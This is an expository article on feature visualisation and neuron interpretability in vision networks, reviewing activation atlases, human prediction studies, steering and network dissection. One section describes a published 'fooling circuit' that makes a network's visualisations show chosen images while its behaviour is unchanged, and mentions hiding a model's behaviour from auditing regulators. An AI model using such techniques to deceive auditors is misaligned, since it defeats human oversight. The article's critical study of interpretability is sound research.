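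The other device is an alignment term, which penalises differences between neighbouring frames in the activations of selected layers. It smooths the last visible jumps, but the frames then influence one another and no longer maximise only their own weighted sums. Lucid's tutorial calls this a "mostly aesthetic experiment". The documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, suggests that the term may be obsolete because shared parameters work well without it.

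Much of the smoothness in the published sequences comes from how the images were made. A sequence in which a swirl slowly becomes an eye helps show what changes, but it is poor evidence that the network represents a continuous range from swirls to eyes.

### Hundreds of neurons at once

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that interpolation shows how a few directions interact, while in reality hundreds do. Layer mixed4d of GoogLeNet has 528 channels, which make 139,128 pairs, and each pair can be weighted in any number of ways, so nobody could look at every combination.

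Looking at every pair would not be enough anyway, because a third neuron can change which image produces the highest sum. Suppose image C gives three neurons the activations (6, 6, 0) and image D gives them (5, 5, 9). C has the higher sum for the first two neurons, 12 to 10, so the image for that pair would not show that D has the higher sum for all three, 19 to 12.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the activation vectors that photographs produce at each position, since these combinations really occur. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* displays such vectors in two ways.

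A semantic dictionary keeps the neurons separate. It takes the vector at one position, sorts the channels by activation, and shows the strongest ones beside their feature visualisations. On a photograph of a dog, these might look like a floppy ear, a snout and some fur. The article uses pictures instead of words because words lose distinctions. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness, and to different surroundings.

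Lucid's version of the dictionary shows only the four strongest channels at each position. If those four have activations of 10 and a hundred others have activations of 2, the display omits five times as much activation as it shows. The format also relies on each neuron having a fairly consistent meaning. Lucid's notebook warns that GoogLeNet's neurons are unusually meaningful, for reasons its authors did not know, and adds that a dictionary can use other axes.

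An activation grid shows one image for the whole vector at each position, arranged in the layout of the photograph. Lucid's *Activation Grids* runs a photograph through the network, takes the vector at each of the 196 positions in mixed4d, and searches for an image that activates the layer in that vector's direction. Cells made independently look incoherent together, with some snouts facing left and others right, so images for similar vectors share parameters here too.

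An image of a vector's direction doesn't reflect its length, so a weak response can look as vivid as a strong one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* corrects for this by scaling the area of each grid cell with the length of its activation vector. Without the cosine weighting described earlier, a cell's image may also match its vector poorly. Each image reflects all the channels but doesn't show what each one contributed.

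### Groups of neurons in one photograph

Hundreds of channels at 196 positions are too much for a person to take in. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find a small number of groups that account for most of the activity. This method writes a table of numbers as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries.

For example, three neurons might have the activations (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (3, 4, 5) at four positions. Each of these is a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each group of neurons. The first vector, (3, 4, 0), is present in the amounts 1, 2, 0 and 1 at the four positions, and the second, (0, 0, 5), in the amounts 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each group thus has a map of where it occurs and a vector that gives its mix of channels. Because this vector is a direction in activation space, it can be visualised as an image.

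For mixed4d, the full table has 196 × 528 = 103,488 activations. Six groups replace them with 1,176 numbers for the maps and 3,168 for the vectors, about 4 percent as many. On real photographs the fit is approximate, and the visualisation omits whatever the six groups cannot reproduce. Requiring the numbers to be non-negative suits activations after ReLU, which are never negative, and prevents one group from cancelling another. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found that this restriction made the groups more independent and more meaningful, but the description less efficient. They judged this from experience and report no measurements for it.

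The code in Lucid also estimates how much each group contributes to a class score, by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient of the score. A photograph of a dog and a cat gave these estimates, with the groups in order from left to right across the image:

| Class | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
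| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups support the dog and slightly oppose the cat, and the two rightmost do the reverse. The third group opposes both. The images alone could not show these effects. But the estimates assume that the score changes in proportion to the activations, and the 2018 article acknowledges that methods of this kind may be unreliable.

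The factorisation can aim at other targets as well. Factorising the gradients would give groups that matter for changing the output, and factorising the estimated contributions would give groups that explain the present output. So there is no single correct set of groups even for one photograph. Nor do the groups carry over to another photograph, for which the calculation has to start again. (Learned dictionaries, which come later, use one set of directions for a whole dataset.)

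### Activation atlases

To get an overview that covers many photographs, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages activation vectors instead of factorising them. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet. All English words consist of 26 letters, but a list of common words says much more about what English can express. An atlas is meant to show the common "words" of a layer, in these steps:

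1. Take the sample of a million activation vectors, one per photograph, leaving out positions at the edges.
2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to place similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Search for an image for each average, using the cosine-weighted objective.

Labels show which class each cell supports most, and cells can be larger where more vectors fall. The atlas of layer mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur below them, followed by legs and feet, bare ground, and finally beaches and water.

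A smaller sample of 100,000 vectors was often enough. The grid has no fixed size, and the article compares choosing one to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram. In some of its later examples, the cells become smaller as the reader zooms in. With the full sample, a grid of 100 × 100 cells would average about a hundred vectors per cell, while a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 would leave about one per cell, so the averages would hardly differ from the vectors of single photographs.

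Averaging can give a vector that no photograph produced. If a cell contains (10, 0) and (0, 10), its average is (5, 5), and the search may return an image like C even though the cell contains no such input. Two identical vectors (5, 5) would have the same average, so the image doesn't show whether the cell contains a real mixture or two separate things. Averaging also weakens rare patterns. For example, nine vectors at (10, 0) and one at (0, 10) average to (9, 1). A plain average gives more weight to longer vectors, so (100, 0) and (0, 10) average to (50, 5). Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages.

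UMAP should keep very different vectors apart, but it flattens hundreds of dimensions into two, so neighbours on the map are not always neighbours in activation space. Clustering algorithms such as k-means group vectors in the original space, so each group's average is close to activations that the network produces. The team tried k-means and two other clustering methods and found the resulting images subjectively worse and harder to interpret. They kept the grid partly for that reason and partly because it allows zooming. This is reasonable for a map that people will explore, but it means that the team chose which averages the atlas shows partly by how the images looked.

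The flattening also limits what we can conclude from a path across the map. One path leads from water to beach to rocky cliffs, and another seems to follow the number of people in a scene. The team drew these paths on the flat map afterwards and doesn't know what route they take through the original space. The cells along a path come from photographs, unlike the frames of an interpolation, but they may not lie on a straight line between its ends.

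The atlas also does not show the structure that neuron arithmetic was meant to reveal. It shows common combinations but not their parts, so it helps little with thinking about new combinations. Carter and colleagues suggest that some form of matrix factorisation might recover part of this structure, but they had not found a way to do it.

Some evidence suggests that the pictures are informative despite the averaging. While comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", the team noticed an image that seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They guessed that a baseball could make the network mistake a whale for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

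They then tested several such mistakes more widely, using ten patches for each and 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong label in about 2 of 5 photographs, and in about half when the team could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, to check whether covering part of the photograph was enough to change the label. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because people used the atlas to predict a mistake before they saw it. But the predictions relied on the class labels as well as the images, and the team tested only one network. They also found that many of the atlas's pictures do not lead to a patch that works.

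## How far an optimised image can be trusted

The baseball test checked a picture by using it to predict what the network would do. Most optimised images are never tested this way. People recognise a snout or a wheel in the image and conclude that the neuron or direction stands for snouts or wheels. *Feature Visualization* supports this step on the grounds that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. But an image can correctly show what causes the highest activation and still be a poor guide to everything else the neuron responds to.

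### One extreme, several appearances

Suppose a neuron's activation is 20 for dog fur, 14 for coarse rope and close to 0 for most other things. Optimising an image to maximise the activation produces fur and no rope, although rope produces 70 percent as much activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, list this omission of weaker responses among the standing criticisms of the method. A collection of photographs that includes some with weaker activations could reveal the response to rope.

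An optimised image may also activate a neuron more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, observed a large gap between the activations of optimised images and those of photographs in one layer of ResNet-50. In Görgün and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, however, images made with the 2017 method usually activated a neuron less than the best photographs did. The layers and settings differed, so apparently some optimised images exceed the range of activations that photographs produce and others stay below the top of it, though the image alone doesn't show which.

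A neuron can also have several appearances, or facets, at the same high level of activation. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* is meant to bring them out. For each image in a set, the computer takes every pair of channels i and j, multiplies their activations at each position, and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of i) × (activation of j)

These numbers form a table called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. The search maximises this term together with the usual activation.

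For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions. If both channels have an activation of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, all four entries of the table are 4. Moving the pattern to the second position leaves the table unchanged, so shifting the same pattern does not improve the score. If the channels are active at different positions instead, the entries are 4, 0, 0 and 4. The cosine similarity between this table and the first is about 0.71, compared with 1 for the shifted pattern, so the term favours a set with both kinds of image.

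The diversity term rewards any difference between images, including differences unrelated to the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that it can add irrelevant details such as eyes, and that it can divide a neuron's facets unnaturally. The images for their ball neuron, for instance, don't separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls. A missing detail is therefore better evidence about the neuron than a present one. An eye in the image may come from the diversity term, but if an image without eyes activates the neuron strongly, the neuron doesn't need eyes.

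Older methods use photographs to find facets. One method groups the activations of many photographs into clusters and makes an image for the centre of each cluster. This can split facets more naturally, but it may not help much in understanding how the network treats data unlike those photographs.

### A network built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They showed this is possible by building a fooling circuit into GoogLeNet.

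The circuit starts with two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is an image from a visualisation search. This is an easy distinction, since the search begins with noise and its images never look like photographs. Three more units then combine these outputs, with k standing for a very large number:

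B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Suppose k is 1,000. For a photograph of a feather, E is 1, the donut unit D might be 1, and the feather unit F might be 8. Then B is ReLU(1 − 1,000) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8 and behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a visualisation search, E is 0, which switches C off and makes A equal to D. The gradient then flows only through the donut unit, and the finished image shows a donut. Anyone who trusted this image would conclude that A detects donuts, although A ignores them in photographs.

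The team added such circuits to the whole last layer, so that visualising each class produced the image of a class 100 places away. They could also make a unit's visualisation show any picture they chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*, by replacing D with a filter that contains it. GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. It fell because the classifier occasionally mistakes one kind of input for the other.

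A variant that needs no classifier adds units with a negative constant so large that no natural image switches them on. A visualisation search produces unusually high activations that do switch them on, and the added units then determine the optimised image. In a ResNet-50 layer, this made the optimised images for all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy.

One could object that nobody builds such circuits by accident, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the attack may rarely be plausible. But they describe how a company could use it to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator that audits the model with feature visualisation. Auditing with photographs instead would not be safe either, since a lower threshold in the variant could manipulate the top photographs too. For ordinary networks, the circuit shows only that an optimised image can be uninformative about how a unit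 responds to photographs.

### The check on an ordinary network

The team examined an unmodified GoogLeNet to find out whether something similar happens without an attacker. They used the units for its output classes because they knew what those units should respond to. If the optimised image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same channels in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity with a rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

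The similarity was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. Photographs of cats produced activations about as far from those of an optimised cat as from those of photographed flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test of only one network, the 2017 method and class units. An image can also do badly on the check because of harmless differences. A picture full of cat faces with no sofa or floor would activate different channels from a photograph of a cat at home, even if cat faces were exactly what activated the unit. The team accepts that low-level details may differ, but argues that activations should match in layers that respond to parts of objects, and in many of those layers they did not. VITAL would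 presumably do better on this check because it copies the activations of real photographs.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when such images could be guaranteed to let someone predict a unit's behaviour. They treat a unit as a function from inputs to activations. Their idealised visualisation shows the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and gives those two values. This is more than a real visualisation provides, since real searches find only local maxima. Someone then has to predict the unit's activation for a new input.

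Always guessing the midpoint of a unit's activation range is wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no method of predicting activations from the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even trained ones. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme inputs and the same two values, but it differs so much elsewhere that the prediction is off by at least half the range. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

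Two functions can have identical visualisations and still give very different values elsewhere. Suppose x and y each range from 0 to 1, and compare 0.9x + 0.1y with 0.1x + 0.9y. Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical, but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Of the function types considered, only constants and straight lines with a single input can be predicted exactly from their visualisations. If a function is known to change slowly enough, a viewer can at least tell which extreme its value at a new input is closer to.

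The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained networks often contain such misleading pairs. It also applies to the five or ten photographs with the highest activations, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues consider optimised images useful for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. Only experiments can settle how well people predict the behaviour of real units from real images.

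### What people predict from the images

Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range to make the task as easy as possible. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

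In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) more directly tested the claim that optimisation isolates causes. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition.

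The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 50.

| Test | Optimised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82 | 92 | near 50 |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 72 | 91 | not tested |
| Second experiment, one strong image | 64 | 73 | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67 | 67 | 60 |

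Optimised images helped in both studies, but photographs helped more in the first study and just as much in the second. Experts did no better than lay people in the study by Borowski and colleagues. Channels chosen for their clear images in the 2017 article did not score significantly higher than random ones, so hand-picked examples seem to be a minor problem.

Defenders of optimised images can object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that the main purpose of explanations is to predict responses to natural inputs. The covered-photograph test is harder to dismiss because it concerns causes. But choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63 percent of the time, so any reference image could add little. A large square also often covers an eye along with most of the face, so the test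 may be too coarse to detect the advantage that defenders claim.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. People did better with photographs than with optimised images on every network. They then made the task slightly harder on two networks by choosing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with optimised images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Activations at the 99th percentile are still far above typical ones, so people apparently learned very little from the images about a unit's ordinary range.

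Even the better scores are probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task on two networks, replacing the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly activating images. This doesn't seem to explain why participants do better with photographs than with optimised images, since Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

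In the tests published with each method, images from the newer methods MACO and VITAL helped people more than the 2017 images did. These results weaken the case against optimised images in general, but most of them concern neurons or classes rather than combinations of neurons.

### Mixtures without a matching photograph

Several of these objections are stronger for mixtures of neurons, because a chosen direction may have no photographs to compare its optimised image with, whereas a neuron that is active on the training data has at least some. Suppose photographs only give two neurons the activations (10, 0), (0, 10) or (2, 2), and we visualise an equal mix of the two. The photographs with the highest projection, about 7.1, activate only one neuron each. Optimisation may find an image that gives (9, 9), with a projection of 12.7, but no photograph activates both neurons strongly, so we have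 none to check that image against.

Different mixtures can also share the same best image, as two of the weightings did in the interpolation example, so the proportions cannot be read from the image. A sum of several neurons can have the facets of each neuron, so a single optimised image can leave out more facets than it would for one neuron.

A lack of matching photographs can also be a reason to optimise. *Feature Visualization* points out that optimisation can show how an example would have to change for an additional neuron to activate, while a fixed collection may contain no such example. The resulting image is a guess about how the network treats unusual inputs, which someone can test as the atlas team tested the baseball.

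A photograph that activates a direction can also reveal little about it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that, in early layers, directions from a sparse autoencoder often respond to only a few patches of a photograph, sometimes one. Showing the active patches then works better than showing the whole photograph.

Human tests of directions are rare. The study by Colin and colleagues is the largest so far, with 377 participants and directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the direction was active in each. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, or described it in words. Median click scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where chance is 50. People can learn something real about directions from these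 materials, but the study doesn't show how much the MACO image contributed. Confidence wasn't a good guide to accuracy either, since participants were most confident about the directions from DINOv2, which had the lowest click score.

### Changing the activations instead of the pixels

Two methods published in 2026 change the activations along a direction and observe the effect, without searching for an image that maximises anything.

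Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use models that combine a vision network with a language model, such as Google's Gemma 3. They feed in a blank white image, add a multiple of a direction to the vision network's activations at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. If h is the activation vector at one position, w the direction and α the strength, the new vector is

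h′ = h + αw

The usual alternative is to show the language model the five photographs that activate the direction most. To compare the two, the team generated new images from each description and checked whether they activated the direction. In Gemma 3, an image generated from a steering description had a 67.5 percent chance of activating the direction more than a random photograph did. For descriptions based on photographs with heatmaps, the chance was 79.1 percent. Combining steering with the photographs raised it to 83.8 percent. Random vectors of the same length did much worse than real directions, so the descriptions do not come from the prompt alone.

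With steering, an accompanying object is less likely to be mistaken for the cause. For one direction, the photographs led to a description of a bird on a branch, while steering led to one of dense, thin branches with berries. In another model, InternVL3, the team examined the 300 directions where the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active areas. In 125 of these, the photographs and heatmaps led to a description of an animal, while steering led to one of a background. The team chose this sample to bring out disagreements, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

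Steering also produces unnatural activations, because a blank image with the same vector added everywhere is unlike any photograph. The description depends on what the language model can put into words. Steering measures how a direction affects later processing, which may differ from what activates that direction.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph and turn the changed activations back into a picture. If a sparse autoencoder gives a direction w an activation of z at some patch, their method replaces the patch's vector h with

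h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the direction's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles that contribution. For example, if h is (3, 4), w is (0.6, 0.8) and z is 2, removing the contribution gives (1.8, 2.4) and doubling it gives (4.2, 5.6). The change applies only to the patches where the direction is most active. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from such vectors, then generates an image from the result.

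The photographs that most strongly activated one direction showed birds with pale tail feathers, but they didn't establish whether the direction responded to the colour, the tail's pose or birds in flight. When the team increased the direction's activation, the tail turned bright white and the rest of the bird stayed much the same.

To measure how much the reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to choose which of two new photographs would activate a direction more. On a set of bird photographs, it was right 66.3 percent of the time when given the strongest examples, and 68.2 percent when given the reconstructions too. Replacing the reconstructions with weak examples, photographs in which the direction is hardly active, raised accuracy to 73.0 percent, and using all three gave 74.8 percent. Adding reconstructions to the strong and weak examples improved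 accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 1.8 points. The reconstructions add information, but much less than the weak examples do.

The method can also handle mixtures of directions. For a direction in the vector that summarises the whole image, the team found the patch directions that influenced it most and changed them together, weighted by their influence. Following the raw gradient instead ruined the picture even at small strengths. The weighted mixtures moved the intended activation the right way 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for single patch directions. In the other cases, the reconstruction may still show a clear visual change even though the activation did not change as intended. The reconstruction network has also learned what images usually look like, so part of the visible change may come from the network itself, as with any learned prior.

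## Whether neurons are easier to interpret than random directions

*Feature Visualization* provisionally concludes that random directions are interpretable less often than neurons. Two earlier studies seem to contradict each other on this question: one found no difference between neurons and random directions, and the other found a large difference. They disagree mostly because they measured different things.

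### Top images for random directions

Before 2013, several teams had interpreted neurons from the images that activate each one most, which assumes that the neurons' axes are special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption by running the same procedure on directions that nobody had any reason to choose. For a neuron i, they looked through a set of images that the network had not trained on and picked those with the highest values of

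⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

They then replaced the basis vector eᵢ with a random vector v and picked the images with the highest values of

⟨φ(x), v⟩

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares the images that most activate individual neurons with those that most activate random directions. It uses a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. For MNIST, it shows a row of about ten digits for each of four neurons and four random directions. One neuron's row and one random direction's row consist almost entirely of 2s. The paper describes the directions in the same terms as the neurons, for example as sensitive to a "lower left loop" or a "round top stroke". For AlexNet, the photographs in each row also seemed to share a meaning, for both neurons and random directions. The paper concludes that the space as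 a whole, rather than the individual neurons, contains the information about meaning.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few rows of pictures. The team judged the rows by eye, without scores or blind raters, and did not compare them with rows of randomly chosen images. Some of their descriptions are also loose enough to fit many images. For example, one neuron is described as responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke, and one random direction to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. The experiment is still useful, because if a random direction can have top images that look alike, finding such images for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is special.

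### Counting matches to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled a set of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers, though textures and scenes apply to whole images. The method treats each channel of a network as if its job were to mark the pixels of one concept, and measures how well it does this:

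1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
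5. Take the concept with the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. If a channel marks 5,000 pixels in a dataset of a million, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 of the marked pixels fall on lamps, the IoU is 2,000/23,000, or about 0.09, so the channel counts as a lamp detector. If the channel marked 5,000 pixels at random, about 100 would fall on lamps and the IoU would be about 0.004. Even if all 5,000 fell on lamps, the IoU would be only 5,000/20,000 = 0.25, because the channel marks fewer pixels than the lamps cover.

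A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of concepts that have at least one detector. Three lamp detectors therefore count as one.

Human raters also checked the labels for the AlexNet channels that people had been able to interpret. They judged whether each label described most of the image patches that strongly activated its channel. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. The method is more reliable in later layers because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that early channels detect.

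### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used this count to test the claim from 2013. If most directions are as interpretable as neurons, replacing all the neurons with random directions should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do. If neurons are more interpretable than most directions, fewer concepts should have detectors after the replacement.

"Network Dissection" examined conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. It applied one random rotation Q to the layer's 256-channel activation vector at every position, which gave 256 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the original channels. It then scored these coordinates in the same way as the original channels and found 80 percent fewer unique detectors among them.

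The rotation does not have to change what the network computes. If f(x) stands for the activations at conv5 and g for the rest of the network, the output is g(f(x)). The rotated activations are r = Qf(x), and the network can process them with

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

where Qᵀ is the rotation that undoes Q. The output is then identical for every image. For example, the rotation used earlier turns (3, 4) into (5, 0). A neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 2) receives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 from the original activations. If we rotate its weights too, they become (2.2, 0.4), and it receives 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11 from the rotated ones. So two networks can agree on every image while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. By this measure, how interpretable a layer's axes are says nothing about how accurate the network is.

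The team also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). In the example with two neurons, the full rotation is about 53 degrees, so α = 0.5 turns the axes by about 27 degrees and gives (3, 4) the coordinates (4.47, 2.24). A rotation of 256 axes consists of turns in many separate planes, and α scales the angle in each of them. The number of detectors decreased as α grew, so it is unlikely that the full rotation produced unusually bad axes by chance.

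A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped significantly in both, but more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

They also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations, since g′ only shows that a suitable network exists. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, rotated their output at random, and retrained the later layers from scratch. The retrained network reached 51.7 percent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. The later layers apparently don't depend much on axes that match concepts. The alignment between neurons and concepts probably arises earlier, and the ReLU applied to each neuron separately is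 an obvious candidate for the cause.

### Why almost any direction has similar top images

Suppose one neuron detects dogs and another detects grass. A dataset has 100 photographs of each of four kinds, and photographs of the same kind produce roughly the same activations.

| Photographs | Dog neuron | Grass neuron | Dot product with (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 8 | 8 | 11.3 |
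| Dogs on sofas | 8 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Empty lawns | 0 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Empty sofas | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction (0.71, 0.71) is an equal mix of the two neurons. Its ten top photographs all show dogs on grass, so they have a clear theme. Nearly every other direction has one too, because the four kinds of photograph form the corners of a square, and unless a direction runs exactly along an axis, one corner lies further along it than the others. For instance, the top photographs for the direction (0.8, −0.6) show dogs on sofas. The clusters in the data are enough to produce matching photographs, whether or not the network uses the direction.

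The neuron's top ten would look less alike than the mixture's, because they would include dogs on grass and dogs on sofas. The neuron does better only further down the ranking. If we mark the 200 photographs with the highest values, which is half of the dataset, the dog neuron marks every dog and nothing else, so its IoU for "dog" is 1. The equal mix marks the 100 dogs on grass, but dogs on sofas and empty lawns tie for the remaining 100 places. If we take 50 of each, the mix marks 150 of the 200 dogs along with 50 lawns, so its IoU for "dog" is 150/250 = 0.6. Its IoU for "grass" is the same.

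The follow-up contains a real example of this. For each of several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best detector among the original channels with the best among the rotated ones. For most concepts, the original channel had a higher IoU and more convincing pictures. But for "head", the rotated channel's top patches also looked highly consistent, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

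The two early results are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked at the very top of each ranking, where random directions do well, while Bau and colleagues looked at a much larger set of strong responses, where random directions do worse. *Feature Visualization* reports a finding between the two and describes it as broadly consistent with both. This adds little independent evidence, however, because the paper gives no rates and its pictures show random directions that were hand-picked for being interpretable.

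### What the rotation test leaves open

A channel can count as a detector only if Broden has a label for what it detects. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept that is hard to name and missing from the dataset. Other concepts are more specific than any label, so a channel that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU for "chair" and might not count as a detector.

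These gaps may affect neurons and random directions unequally, which would skew the comparison. Each label in Broden corresponds to an English word, but a random direction could respond consistently to something English has no word for. The 80 percent figure would then overstate the difference. Having people describe the rotated channels in their own words would have been a good check, but the raters judged only the original channels.

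The labels also depend on the 0.5 percent threshold, so they describe only each channel's strongest responses. At that threshold, one channel that Zhou and colleagues examined responds to paintings and another to horses. At a much looser threshold, the best match for both is the colour brown.

Using random directions also limits the conclusion. The squares of a direction's 256 entries must add up to 1, so a typical entry of a random direction is about 1/16 in size. Such a direction blends the whole layer and is almost never close to a mix of two or three related neurons. The test therefore shows that neurons match more concepts than a typical direction does, but not that they match more than the best directions. This is why later researchers compare neurons with directions that an algorithm has learned.

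All of the rotation tests also used AlexNets, so it isn't clear how far the result extends. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet than in AlexNet, but didn't rotate those networks. They also found that AlexNet had significantly fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations during training, although it was about as accurate. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet also uses batch normalisation and had the most detectors, although it also had many more channels.

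A match between a channel and a label doesn't show that the network uses the channel. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether it does by switching channels off in VGG-16, another scene classifier. The four channels that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting them to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent (guessing would give 50). Switching off the 20 most important channels lowered it to 53.5 percent, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Channels that mattered to many kinds of scene also tended to match a concept more closely.

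This is good evidence that individual channels have recognisable functions. But the team did not remove random directions in the same way, so the result doesn't show how channels compare with other directions. The 20 most important axes of a rotated layer might matter just as much for ski resorts.

### The interpretability illusion

The example with dogs and grass used one dataset. Other photographs would form other clusters, and the same direction could have a different theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found directions in BERT, a language model from Google, whose theme changed with the dataset.

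They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer, treating each entry as a neuron. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as a bomber being rammed in 1940. The top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Anyone who had seen the top sentences from only one source would probably have felt sure of what the neuron detects.

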